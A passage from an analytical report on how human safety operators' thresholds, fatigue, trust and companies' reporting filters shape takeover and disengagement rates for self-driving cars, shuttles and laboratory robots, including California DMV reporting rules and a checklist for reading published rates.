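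- **Alertness tests.** Operators in Waymo's framework rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9 when they start or resume work, and a score of 6 or more suggests an extra break. If they have had little to do for a while, the car may ask a question that they answer with a button on the steering wheel. Earlier research found that such tasks improve alertness only briefly.
- **Second operators.** Uber went back to two people per car. Waymo lets qualified operators work alone with some software versions.

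Waymo found that a second operator did not reliably guard against fatigue. The person in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face properly, may be reluctant to report a colleague and can also get tired. Some drivers relied on their partner to notice their fatigue instead of watching for it themselves. These findings are consistent with the NTSB's view of the second operator as an extra person watching the road, since a colleague may be good at spotting pedestrians even if they are poor at noticing that the driver is tired.

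Neither Waymo's framework nor the NTSB's account of Uber's changes reports a measured effect on drowsiness, missed hazards or takeovers. Favaro and colleagues say many of the methods still need validation for this kind of work.

A programme that reduces lapses of attention could make the vehicle look worse. If new cameras stopped the operator in the lapse example from looking away, takeovers would rise by 50 percent, from 3.70 to 5.55 per 1,000 miles. The analyst should therefore add the dates of new cameras and shift rules to the chart of software releases and policy changes.

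### Checking the shifts

The analyst can first plot operator-initiated takeovers and hand-backs per mile by hour of shift, time since the last break and time of day. Operator fatigue doesn't affect the software's hand-backs, so if they decline along with takeovers late in the shift, easier roads are a likely reason. Takeovers that fall over two hours and recover after a break suggest fatigue or lapses rather than growing trust, since trust built up over months shouldn't disappear after a short rest.

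The next check is to compare takeover rates in the first and last hours of shifts on the same route with the same software. A fixed loop like the 11.2-mile one that Uber drove in Tempe is ideal. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-third fall in the rate, the analyst needs about 120 takeovers from first hours and 80 from last hours. At 5.55 takeovers per 1,000 miles, the first hours alone require more than 21,000 miles, and more still because takeovers cluster. The comparison should include only completed shifts, because the most tired operators may go home before the last hour.

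Fatigue is harder to detect on night shifts because traffic changes as the operator tires. With fewer cars and pedestrians, fewer worrying situations arise, but darkness can make the remaining hazards harder to see. The last hour of an evening shift may have few takeovers because the streets are empty, rather than because the operator is tired.

Staggered shifts can help separate the effect of hours on shift from that of time of day. If one operator starts at 4 p.m. and another at 10 p.m., both can drive the same route at 11 p.m., one in the eighth hour of a shift and the other in the second. The analyst should also ask how long each has been awake. According to CDC's *Driver Fatigue on the Job*, 17 hours without sleep impairs people about as much as a blood alcohol content of 0.05 percent, so someone who got up at 6 a.m. would reach that point at 11 p.m. even if their shift had just begun.

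Finally, the takeover rate needs to be read beside gaze data and hard-braking events, whether the operator or the software did the braking. The likely patterns late in a shift are:

| What changed | Takeovers per mile | Eyes on the road | Hard braking and near misses | Hand-backs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher criterion | Fewer, especially precautionary ones | Same | More | Level or slightly higher |
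| Lower sensitivity | Slightly fewer, or more | Same | More | Level |
| Lapses | Fewer of both kinds | Less | More | Level, with slower responses |
| Quieter traffic | Fewer | Same | Usually fewer | Usually fewer |

If the gaze data are good enough, the analyst can divide takeovers by the miles the operator spent watching. In the lapse example, the operator watched for 667 of every 1,000 miles and took over 3.70 times, which gives the original 5.55 takeovers per 1,000 watched miles. This correction assumes that the watched and unwatched miles were equally difficult.

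Gaze data will miss some lapses because people can look at the road while thinking about something else. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it, so gaze tracking alone would have classified them as attentive.

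## Applying the same checks to shuttles, delivery robots and laboratory robots

Training, incentives, trust and fatigue affect people who supervise shuttles and robots much as they affect test drivers, although the risks are often different. A researcher testing a robot arm rarely has to worry about pedestrians, but a bad collision could bend the gripper or burn out a motor. The cost of that damage often determines how early the researcher presses stop.

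The formula for the ideal criterion shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose two laboratories test identical robots, and in a series of trials each robot meets as many hazards and harmless situations as the invented vehicle does in 1,000 miles. The first laboratory has spare parts, but the second has none, so a missed hazard does it ten times as much harm. With a sensitivity of 2, the second laboratory's ideal criterion is 1.15 lower. If the first laboratory uses a criterion of 2 and the second uses 0.85, the first stops its robot about 6 times and the second about 41 times.

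There is little evidence on how real people behave in this situation. *Failure Is an Option* points out that few researchers have studied people's tolerance of robot failures, especially failures that could damage property or injure someone. An analyst should at least ask each laboratory what its hardware costs, how long repairs take and who pays for them.

With delivery robots, the main difference is often that one person watches several machines by video. Suppose a trial starts with an attendant walking beside each robot and later switches to one operator who watches four robots, one screen at a time. If worrying situations are brief and equally likely on every screen, the operator sees only a quarter of them. Takeovers per mile then fall by 75 percent, although the robots are no better. The robots' software would still hand back control just as often. If the company records which video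 feed was on screen, the analyst can correct the rate as with gaze data, by counting only the miles that somebody watched.

### What a shuttle's records contain

From July to December 2023, a company called Beep ran a low-speed automated shuttle that carried passengers around the University of North Carolina at Charlotte with an attendant on board. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's final report, *CASSI at UNC Charlotte* (2024), compares this pilot with an earlier one in which Beep ran the same vehicle in a park in Cary. The hourly rates and the manual time per disengagement below are calculated from the report's figures.

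| | Cary park | Charlotte campus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours operated | 331.3 | 625.4 |
| Disengagements | 179 | 267 |
| Disengagements per hour | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Time in autonomous mode | 98.3% | 91.0% |
| Manual time per disengagement | about 2 minutes | about 13 minutes |

The campus route was harder to drive, with four traffic signals instead of one and a mix of buses, bicycles, scooters and pedestrians, but its disengagement rate was 21 percent lower. The share of time in manual mode was five times as high, which fits the harder route better. A shuttle already in manual mode can't disengage again, so a few long interruptions can produce a lower count than many short ones. Dividing disengagements by autonomous hours instead of all operating hours narrows the difference in rates to 15 percent.

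The count also leaves out a common kind of takeover, pressing the "STOP" button on the shuttle's screen. Beep trained attendants to press it when a pedestrian or cyclist approached, and to avoid switching to manual driving unless they had to. According to Beep, pressing the button does not cause a manual disengagement. The comparison of the two pilots does not report how often attendants pressed it, so the campus attendants could have intervened much more often than the park attendants while recording fewer disengagements per hour.

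The Town of Cary's public *CASSI at UNC Charlotte disengagement* dataset has 267 records of individual events. Its fields include the date, time, place, weather, speed, cause, and who or what started the disengagement, but none identifies the attendant. Records from a separate log of traffic signal problems are less detailed than the rest.

Some of the listed causes also involve a human decision. Signalized intersections account for 45 percent of the disengagements, and the dataset includes in that category cases where attendants drove manually to avoid stopping at a green light. An attendant with a car close behind might do this sooner than one on an empty road. According to NCDOT's data documentation, attendants also entered some of the operating data by hand and the shuttle's computer supplied the rest, so a careless attendant could make the shuttle look more reliable.

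In *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025) used the pilot's records to study delays. They estimated that a disengagement cut the shuttle's expected speed on a stretch of route by about 55 percent. Their model lets this effect vary between stretches of road but not between attendants, and they acknowledge that they did not account for differences in human behaviour during disengagements.

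Their counts show why it would help to know who the attendant was. On one stretch beside student housing, disengagements for safety and interactions with others rose from 1 in July to 11 in August, then fell to zero in September. Students moving in could have caused the August peak, but so could a new attendant or a change in Beep's instructions, and the published records don't include enough information to tell these explanations apart.

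Beep's shift roster might be enough to fix this, because the records include dates and times. If two attendants had each worked half the hours, 267 independent events would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 40 percent between their rates. The real test would be weaker, because events cluster and some are hand-backs.

### When a robot becomes unreliable partway through

Researchers can learn more about supervisors by making a robot fail on purpose. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, participants took a real robot through a slalom course. They could let it drive itself or switch to shared control. The robot became unreliable at preset places, and participants had so much other work that they needed its autonomy to finish in time. After each wrong turn, an audio message announced the number of wrong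 turns so far and the penalty.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, analysed the switches between the two modes:

| When reliability dropped | All switches | Switches prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 125 | 11 |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 |
| Late in the run | 94 | 11 |

These totals include switches back to autonomy. With only two modes, the switches must alternate, so roughly half were takeovers. A drop in the middle of the run produced 45 percent more switches than an early drop and 93 percent more than a late one. Two test programmes with the same faults could therefore have different takeover rates because the faults occurred at different times. Part of the gap may be because a late drop leaves less of the run in which to switch.

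More than 90 percent of the switches were not prompted by a warning, so an analyst who had only the list of announced errors could not have explained most of them.

The evidence on how quickly people switched is mixed. Kaniarasu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which switches away from autonomy took twice as long when the drop came in the middle as when it came early. But among switches that followed a warning, they found that responses were slowest when the drop came early. This second result rests on very little data, because there were only 39 such switches and the researchers excluded those in which the participant had made another turn after the warning.

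The trust ratings show the risk of relying on questionnaires. Participants who received more warnings before switching reported less trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (a correlation of 0.42). In the test-track study of cars, by contrast, drivers with low trust steered earlier. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that participants could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. The correlation between warnings and time in full autonomy may also arise because people who stay in that mode longer give the robot more time to make mistakes and trigger warnings.

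Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, studied changes in trust during the run, which a questionnaire at the end can miss, and the effects of having the robot display how confident it is. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 participants took part without this feedback and 16 with it. Feedback increased switching between modes but made no difference to trust.

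A new display could therefore change a robot's takeover rate even if its driving and its operators' trust in it stayed the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group without feedback had a mean age of 37 and the group with feedback had a mean age of 22. Pay in these experiments depended partly on speed, which gave everyone a reason to let the robot drive itself.

Other researchers have tried to build a model of human trust into the robot's software. Xu and Dudek's *OPTIMo* (2015) estimates how much a person trusts a robot while working with it. If such a model uses takeovers as an input, an analyst can't treat its estimates as independent evidence of why takeovers changed.

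The order in which a robot does its tasks can also affect its takeover rate. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm cleared a table that held a wine glass, among other objects. When the arm went for the glass first, people with little trust in it intervened unnecessarily. A planner that took trust into account sometimes made the robot fail deliberately, to adjust the person's trust and improve the team's results. Laboratories that compare arms should therefore use the same task order or randomise it.

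### Who stops a trial and what they know

Laboratories increasingly test general-purpose robot policies, which are programs that have learned to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Comparing these policies at many sites means relying on many evaluators.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 paired comparisons at seven universities. In each one, the evaluator chose a task, ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, and scored both. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in its Open Track, which had 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. In its Fine-tune Track, each policy first learned from 100 demonstrations of a task and then had 25 trials at it.

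The main texts of the two papers describe the following arrangements:

| | Atreya and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When a trial ends early | A specially trained evaluator intervenes while screening new policies; later trials run until success or timeout | Evaluators may stop Fine-tune Track trials |
| Reason for stopping | Unsafe action or damage to the robot | Risk of damage to the robot or objects |
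| Force limit | None given | None given |
| Does the evaluator know the policy? | No, in the paired comparisons | No, in the Open Track; not stated for the Fine-tune Track |
| Agreement between evaluators judging the same trial | No figure | No figure |

Atreya and colleagues compare the person who screens new policies to a test driver. Other evaluators see only the policies that pass this screening, so that person's threshold could affect which policies enter the ranking. They don't report how many policies failed.

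In the Fine-tune Track, a stopped trial counts as a failure with no progress, even if the robot had nearly finished. Evaluators also ended two series of trials early for safety reasons. A policy called LingBot-VLA v2 attempted only one of its 25 trials at a drawer task, and GR00T N1.7 attempted nine of 25 at a microwave task. The researchers scored the remaining trials as zero.

A score of zero is reasonable if the aim is to judge whether a policy is usable, because nobody would keep using one that might break the equipment. But it also makes the score depend on the evaluator's patience. On the two-armed robot used for these tasks, LingBot-VLA v2 came last of five policies, with average progress of 48.3 percent, just behind GR00T N1.7 with 52.6 percent. If LingBot-VLA v2's 24 missing drawer trials had averaged 23 percent progress, it would have finished ahead of GR00T N1.7 on the published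 scores, so the order of the bottom two depended partly on the evaluator's decision to stop after one trial.

The researchers checked whether different groups of sites produced the same Open Track rankings. They repeatedly split the sites in half and compared how the two halves ordered each pair of policies. The halves agreed on about 85 percent of pairs for the two-armed robot and for the Franka, a research-grade arm, but on only 59 percent for the low-cost SO-101. Guessing would give 50 percent. The halves also had different tasks and surroundings, so this is a useful check on the rankings but doesn't measure agreement between evaluators. Measuring that would require several people to judge the same trials.

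In smaller laboratories, the evaluator may also have built one of the systems being tested. Someone who knows their own policy is running may give it more time to recover, or may recognise a familiar fault and stop it sooner. Hiding the policy's name helps, but its movements still influence the evaluator. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. An evaluator with a stop button might likewise be less patient with a robot that hesitates.

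### Two laboratories testing the same arm

In this invented example, two laboratories each run 100 trials with the same robot arm. The cautious laboratory stops the arm at the first unexpected contact. The patient laboratory stops it only when it is about to press with more than 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four litres of water, because a force above that would cause damage. Both laboratories follow their rules perfectly, and the arm behaves identically in both.

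| What the arm would do if nobody stopped it | Trials | Stops at the cautious laboratory | Stops at the patient laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unexpected contact | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact of up to 40 newtons | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Contact of more than 40 newtons | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 8 |

The cautious laboratory reports 30 stops and the patient one reports 8. If the arm completes every trial without contact and 18 of the 22 with light contact, its success rate is 70 percent at the cautious laboratory and 88 percent at the patient one. Under a standard statistical test, the chance of a gap in stops this large would be less than 1 in 10,000 if both laboratories had the same underlying stop rate. The underlying rates do differ, but only because operators at the cautious laboratory stop the same arm sooner.

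Force recordings would show how often contact occurred, whether or not the operator stopped the trial. Suppose both laboratories log the force throughout each trial and count any unexpected contact above 2 newtons. The cautious laboratory finds 30 trials with contact, all of which it stopped. The patient laboratory also finds 30, but it stopped only 8 of them. Under the shared rule of stopping at first contact, both would have had 30 stops.

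If the patient laboratory had instead logged contact in only 8 trials, the arms or their surroundings really would have differed. Real counts would rarely match exactly, and with 100 trials at each laboratory, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 12.

The laboratories can't use their existing records to compare damaging contacts, because a trial that the cautious laboratory stopped at 3 newtons might have reached 5 newtons or 60 if the arm had kept moving. An analyst can still apply an early stop rule to trials that ran longer.

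To compare damaging contacts, both laboratories would need to run new trials in which software stops the arm at 40 newtons. The researchers would keep their stop buttons for emergencies, and the log would record manual and automatic stops separately, with the force at each. If one laboratory still recorded many manual stops at 5 newtons, its researchers would be stopping the arm earlier than the shared rule requires. Both laboratories would also need the same sensors in the same places, since a force sensor in the wrist won't detect the arm's elbow hitting the table.

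## Judging published takeover rates from different companies

For more than a decade, people comparing takeover rates from different companies mostly used California's disengagement reports. Every company that tested self-driving vehicles on the state's public roads had to file its disengagements and autonomous miles each year with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published them. These figures depend on whether an operator decides to take over and whether the company later decides that the takeover belongs in its report.

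### Google's report for 2015

Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles in California. Google told its drivers to take over if they had any doubt, and it acknowledged many thousands of disengagements but reported 341. In 272 of those, the technology failed and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, Google judged that safe operation had required the driver to step in. When Google replayed those 69 in a simulator, the car touched something in 13.

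| What is counted | Events | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disengagements | Many thousands | Not published | Not published |
| Reportable disengagements | 341 | 0.80 | 1,244 |
| Started by the driver for safety | 69 | 0.16 | 6,150 |
| Contact in simulation | 13 | 0.03 | 32,641 |

Every row describes the same cars, drivers and roads. The rate falls by a factor of 26 from the second row to the last only because of differences in what Google counted. The top row has no number, though it would be the most useful for judging the drivers' threshold for taking over.

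Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the figures to argue that the cars still needed drivers. In *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, the group's privacy director, John Simpson, asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel when the technology had failed 272 times and drivers had felt compelled to intervene 69 times. This argument doesn't require comparing Google with other companies. Even the strictest count included 13 occasions on which a car without a driver would probably have hit something.

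### Why the Mercedes-Benz figure does not rank the cars

In the same round of reports, Mercedes-Benz listed 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles. That is 589 per 1,000 miles, or 733 times Google's reported rate. Little of this gap is due to chance, because a count of 1,024 independent events is accurate to within about 6 percent.

Google's filter could account for a large part of the gap. If "many thousands" meant 10,000, Google's unfiltered rate would have been about 24 per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz's rate would have been 25 times as high instead of 733 times. If it meant 5,000, Mercedes-Benz's rate would have been 50 times as high. These totals are guesses, but the comparison depends heavily on the actual total, which Google did not publish.

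The operators could account for much of the rest. In the earlier example of one vehicle with three operators, the most cautious operator took over 57 times as often as the most patient. Multiplying that difference by the 29-fold difference in counting (10,000 against 341) gives a gap of about 1,700-fold, more than twice the actual one. Identical cars could therefore, in principle, have produced these two reports.

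Nobody has shown that differences between safety operators caused the gap between Google's and Mercedes-Benz's takeover rates. Google had driven 244 times as far as Mercedes-Benz and may well have had the better car. But an analyst couldn't conclude that from the two rates without knowing what Mercedes-Benz told its drivers, which roads they used and which disengagements each company left out.

### What the old rule asked for

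Google and the California DMV have described the scope of the reporting rule differently. Google left out takeovers that weren't needed for safe operation. When the DMV explained in 2026 why it was dropping the reports, it said the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

The definition given earlier is closer to Google's reading. Apart from technology failures, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covers only cases in which safe operation "requires" the test driver to take "immediate manual control". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* shows that the same definition was still in force in September 2024. Takeovers that a driver makes routinely at every construction zone meet neither condition.

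But the rule didn't specify whose judgement counted. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian usually believes that safety requires it, while a reviewer with a simulator may later conclude that it didn't. One company could count takeovers by the driver's judgement and another by the reviewer's, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the rule. The California DMV's own summaries were even less precise. Its February 2026 announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, refers to takeovers because of technology failures "or other concerns".

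The state's description fits an abandoned draft better than the rule companies had been following. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 version of the proposed regulations, shows the draft as deleted text. The draft would have covered any deactivation that the test driver considered appropriate, whatever a simulation predicted, except during planned tests or at the edge of the permitted area. Companies could no longer have left out precautionary takeovers. The published rate would have depended even more on each operator's threshold for taking over, but outsiders would at least have seen the full count.

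### The operator's threshold and the company's filter

A company that reports only warranted takeovers can reduce its operators' influence on the rate but can't eliminate it. Even if the company could identify warranted takeovers perfectly, the most cautious of the three operators in the earlier example would have 1.68 reported takeovers per 1,000 miles and the most patient 0.32. The gap between them would shrink from 57-fold to about fivefold. Filtering can remove needless takeovers but can't add the ones a patient operator failed to make, so the operator who misses the most hazards would still have the lowest rate.

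Real filters are imperfect, and companies can change them. Apple's switch in July 2018 to reporting only "important disengagements" cut its published rate by a factor of about 6,200, as described earlier. Apple had already objected to the state's reporting requirements in 2017, arguing that they did not give the public transparent and intuitive data, according to 9to5Mac. In a December 2018 letter to the state accompanying its first report, Apple described its disclosures for the period up to June 2018 as "over-inclusive", according to AppleInsider.

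At the earlier rate of about three disengagements a mile, Apple's cars would have disengaged roughly 175,000 times in the 56,135 miles after the switch, but Apple reported only 28. Two of those were collisions in which another motorist struck an Apple car, so an "important" disengagement did not necessarily mean that Apple's system had made a mistake.

Apple probably widened its count again later. It reported roughly 6,000 disengagements for 2022, about 73 percent of California's 8,216. At its 2018 rate of one important disengagement every 2,005 miles, that many would have required about 12 million miles of driving. All the companies testing in California together reported a little over 9 million miles for 2023. Apple's figures from 2017 to 2022 make it look as if a terrible system became excellent and then much worse, but changes in the counting could explain both shifts.

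### What the later reports contain

In a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan and colleagues found that drivers started an average of 86 percent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". They also found that each company defined a reportable takeover in its own way.

The descriptions are too repetitive to show how many of the takeovers were precautionary. Only 542 of the 14,778 disengagement reports, or 4 percent, had distinct descriptions, and most of the rest repeated the same phrases. When a company enters the same sentence for thousands of takeovers, an analyst can't tell near misses from takeovers by a nervous operator.

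The published causes also depend on which companies are reporting. Control problems, such as poor steering or braking, rose from 11 percent of the distinct descriptions in 2022 to 28 percent in 2023. Bosch started reporting in 2023, supplied 45 percent of that year's distinct descriptions, and mostly wrote about control, so the rise does not necessarily show a new weakness in the technology.

Earlier data had similar problems. Khan and colleagues describe a study of the 159,840 disengagements in the reports from September 2014 to November 2018. Its researchers removed about 147,000 of them, or 92 percent, because two companies had labelled every driver takeover simply as "operator takeover". An industry-wide average for those years would mostly have reflected how those two companies kept their records.

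The last full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that period, and the California DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Its announcement gives no figures for individual companies. Consumer Watchdog extracted some from the state's data in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*:

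| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 | 646 |

On these figures, Zoox drove three times as far as Waymo between disengagements. The gap is too large to be luck, since an average of 20 independent events is compatible with counts from about 12 to 31. It could still come from differences in the filters, the operators or the roads.

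The mileage can also be misleading. Companies don't have to report disengagements during commercial operation, so a company such as Waymo reports only its testing outside its commercial service. That testing may involve new vehicles or harder places. Some test miles also have no safety operator. In the previous year's reports, 552,895 of 4,498,066 miles (12 percent) were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Including these miles lowers a company's takeover rate because nobody was in the driver's seat to take over.

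### The dispute over ranking

Nuro's figure of 646 miles between disengagements is an average. If disengagements occur at random, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would contain none. Consumer Watchdog, which treats the rates as evidence of what the cars can do, wrote that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. The claim appeared in a piece criticising a ballot measure filed by Nuro's partner, Uber.

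The group's point about the change from one year to the next is stronger. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646, so its disengagement rate roughly tripled. The company should explain the change, but worse software is only one possible cause. For the invented vehicle, the unfiltered takeover rate would triple if operators lowered their criterion from 2 to 1.4, and a briefing about a new vehicle might be enough to make them lower it that far.

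The safety engineer Philip Koopman, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith and the consultant Brad Templeton have all argued against using the figures to rank companies. The trade press has often ranked them anyway, or has treated every disengagement as a fault. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* described the 2,578 disengagements that nine companies reported for 2016 as failures, although the article itself included cases in which the driver only suspected a problem.

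According to The Robot Report, some critics wanted to keep the comparison but weight the data for the difficulty of the driving. This would help correct for differences in roads, but not for differences in the instructions that companies driving the same streets give their operators.

Consumer Watchdog's strongest argument is for publishing the data. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that the group called crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology". Without the reports, nobody outside Apple would have known that it had changed its count. A takeover rate can be worth publishing because it prompts questions, even if it is too weak to rank companies.

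Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to compare a company with itself over time. Companies like this approach too. Waymo (2019), for example, announced that its disengagement rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles in 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. This approach avoids differences between companies' definitions of a disengagement, as long as the company keeps its own definition fixed.

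But operators' thresholds for taking over can drift within a company. The California DMV observed in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that manufacturers "consistently add and remove safety drivers" while they hold a permit. The state also required companies to match drivers' instruction to the technical maturity of the system, so training was supposed to change as the software improved. This makes sense for safety, but it makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret, because a change in the takeover rate could come from the training or the software.

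The size of a change in a reported takeover rate helps show whether operators could have caused it. Suppose the operators of the invented vehicle start with a criterion of 2, and their company reports only warranted takeovers. They would have to raise their criterion to 2.67 to halve the reported rate without any change in the vehicle. Missed hazards would then rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. That shift is large but possible. To cut the rate by a factor of 15, they would have to miss 97 percent of all hazards, and the resulting crashes would soon make this obvious.

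Waymo's reported rate fell by a factor of about 15 between its 2015 and 2025 reports, from 0.80 to 0.052 per 1,000 miles. Differences between operators are unlikely to be the main reason for a drop that large. The main reason is probably better software, unless Waymo also narrowed its criteria for which takeovers to report or began including easier testing in the figures. A drop of 20 or 30 percent in one year is much weaker evidence that a company improved, because differences between operators could more easily explain it.

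### The rules approved in April 2026

California approved its new regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The narrower count that replaces disengagements covers takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

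Under the January 2026 text, companies file these reports every month, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect (26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval). Each entry has a date, a time, coordinates and a description of the cause. Companies also file their monthly autonomous miles, so readers can calculate a new rate, the number of takeovers in response to system failures per autonomous mile.

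The industry had pushed for this. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, stakeholders wanted to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The department agreed, and its final statement adds that the new data should reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

That is a sensible aim, since most takeovers by cautious operators are precautionary. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt should no longer look worse for doing so. But the new count works like the filter described above, so two companies with identical vehicles could still report different rates, and the one with more patient operators would look better.

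The new rule also makes the reported rate depend more on the judgment of the person who classifies each takeover. If an operator brakes because the car has not yet slowed for a pedestrian, somebody has to decide whether the car was malfunctioning or was about to brake by itself. Suppose two companies use the invented vehicle and operators with a criterion of 2, and both correctly report every warranted takeover. If one misclassifies 10 percent of the precautionary takeovers as responses to a failure and the other misclassifies 40 percent, the first reports 1.5 takeovers per 1,000 miles and the second reports 2.8.

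Companies can disagree even more about what counts as a "malfunction." A car can fail to see a cyclist because a sensor has broken, or because its working sensors and software are not good enough. Khan and colleagues describe a study that separated these two causes in more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. It attributed 14 percent to faults and 69 percent to insufficiencies, such as missed objects and wrong predictions. A company that counted only faults would report 14 percent of those events, while one that counted both would report 83 percent, about six times as many.

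The January 2026 text favours the broader reading. It includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and it lists the weather and the actions of other road users as possible causes. A car that works as designed but plans a clumsy turn is still a borderline case. Until the state publishes examples or checks how companies classify the same footage, analysts should expect companies to classify such cases differently.

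Companies must report failures regardless of what a simulation predicts about the outcome, so they can't leave out a failure because the simulated car hit no one. But the wording doesn't clearly stop them from using a simulation earlier, to decide whether the system failed at all.

The state will also collect reports of hard braking. A company must report when its system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Nobody has to judge whether an event qualifies, but operators can still affect the count because the rule covers braking by the automated system. An operator who takes over early prevents the system from braking hard, so a fleet with cautious operators may report fewer of these events.

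The abandoned draft would have required companies to record the software version, the vehicle, and who or what started each disengagement. The January text doesn't require companies to include the software version, the vehicle, or anything about the operator in reports of system failures, so an analyst will still need the company's own records to find out whether a change in the rate followed a new software release or a change of operators.

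### Figures from Tesla owners

Some Tesla owners record when they take over from the car's driver assistance, and volunteers combine the records into miles per takeover. Owners choose whether to take part, which drives to record and what counts as a takeover, and they have no common training. In Sina Nordhoff's 103 interviews, users described switching the system off because they expected it to fail, but also because they were frustrated or a passenger was uncomfortable. A quieter or smoother software version could therefore improve the owners' figures without preventing any crashes. The data may help find places where many owners have the same trouble, but they are a poor basis for comparing Tesla with companies that employ trained operators.

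### A checklist for reading a published rate

1. **Find the definition and its date.** Check whether the company counted every takeover, only those it considered necessary, or only those linked to a system failure. If the definition changed during the period, as Apple's did in July 2018, calculate a separate rate for each part.
2. **Separate hand-backs from operators' takeovers.** In Google's 2015 report, the software had started 272 of the 341 events, so the total said little about its drivers.
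3. **Ask for the count before any filter.** The ratio between the raw and published counts shows how much the company removed. Ask who classified the events, and whether they used a simulator.
4. **Check the miles.** Look for driverless miles in the total and commercial miles missing from it. A change in either can move the rate.
5. **Compare the operating domains.** Two rates from different streets, speeds or hours need an adjustment before anyone discusses software.
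6. **Find out what the operators had been told.** California companies had to give the state an outline of their driver training, and the 2025 proposal added a deadline of 10 business days for sending in material changes. These outlines are worth requesting, though they may not include the takeover policy.
7. **Count the events.** For independent events, the margin of error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the count. That gives about 45 percent for 20 events and 20 percent for 100. Takeovers that cluster by operator or drive make it wider.
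8. **Work out what operators would have had to do.** Assume that the machines are identical and calculate how far the operators' thresholds would have to differ to produce the gap. If a modest difference is enough, the rates are weak evidence about the machines.
9. **Leave the companies unranked if the definitions, filters or instructions are unknown.** A large gap is still a good reason to ask both companies for their raw logs.

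## Measuring operators' thresholds and designing a fair comparison

A company that runs its own test can measure differences between operators that outsiders have to guess. It decides which operators supervise each software version and what they know about it. It can also show all its operators the same scenes and see who acts first.

### Showing every operator the same scenes

To estimate an operator's threshold for taking over, the company needs both dangerous and harmless scenes. Jiang and colleagues showed 27 people identical robot runs, but every run contained a planned failure, so the study could not measure how often each person would have stepped in needlessly. The company also can't rely on asking people how well they judge. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10 and experienced participants 6.8, yet the robot covered no more ground after a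 novice's help than it did alone.

Video tests for drivers often have the same gap. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* describes a test with 24 scored clips of 8 to 15 seconds, each with exactly one hazard. Its scoring rule is still worth copying. Each clip has a hazard window, which opens when the hazard starts to emerge and closes when braking could no longer prevent a collision. For safety operators, an action inside the window is a hit and a later action is a miss. An operator who acts before the window opens was reacting to something else, so the analyst should count that clip separately.

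The company also has to know how each scene would have ended. Harmless scenes can come from drives that stayed safe without anyone intervening. Dangerous ones can come from a simulator or a closed course, where engineers can let the failure happen. The clips should stop before the outcome is visible, and the engineers should label them using the same written safety rule the company uses on the road.

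Suppose operators A and B each watch 40 dangerous and 80 harmless scenes and press a brake pedal whenever they would take over. The analyst first adds 0.5 to each count of presses and 1 to each number of scenes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe this correction in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. It prevents the infinite z values that rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give. As before, sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion is −z(false-alarm rate).

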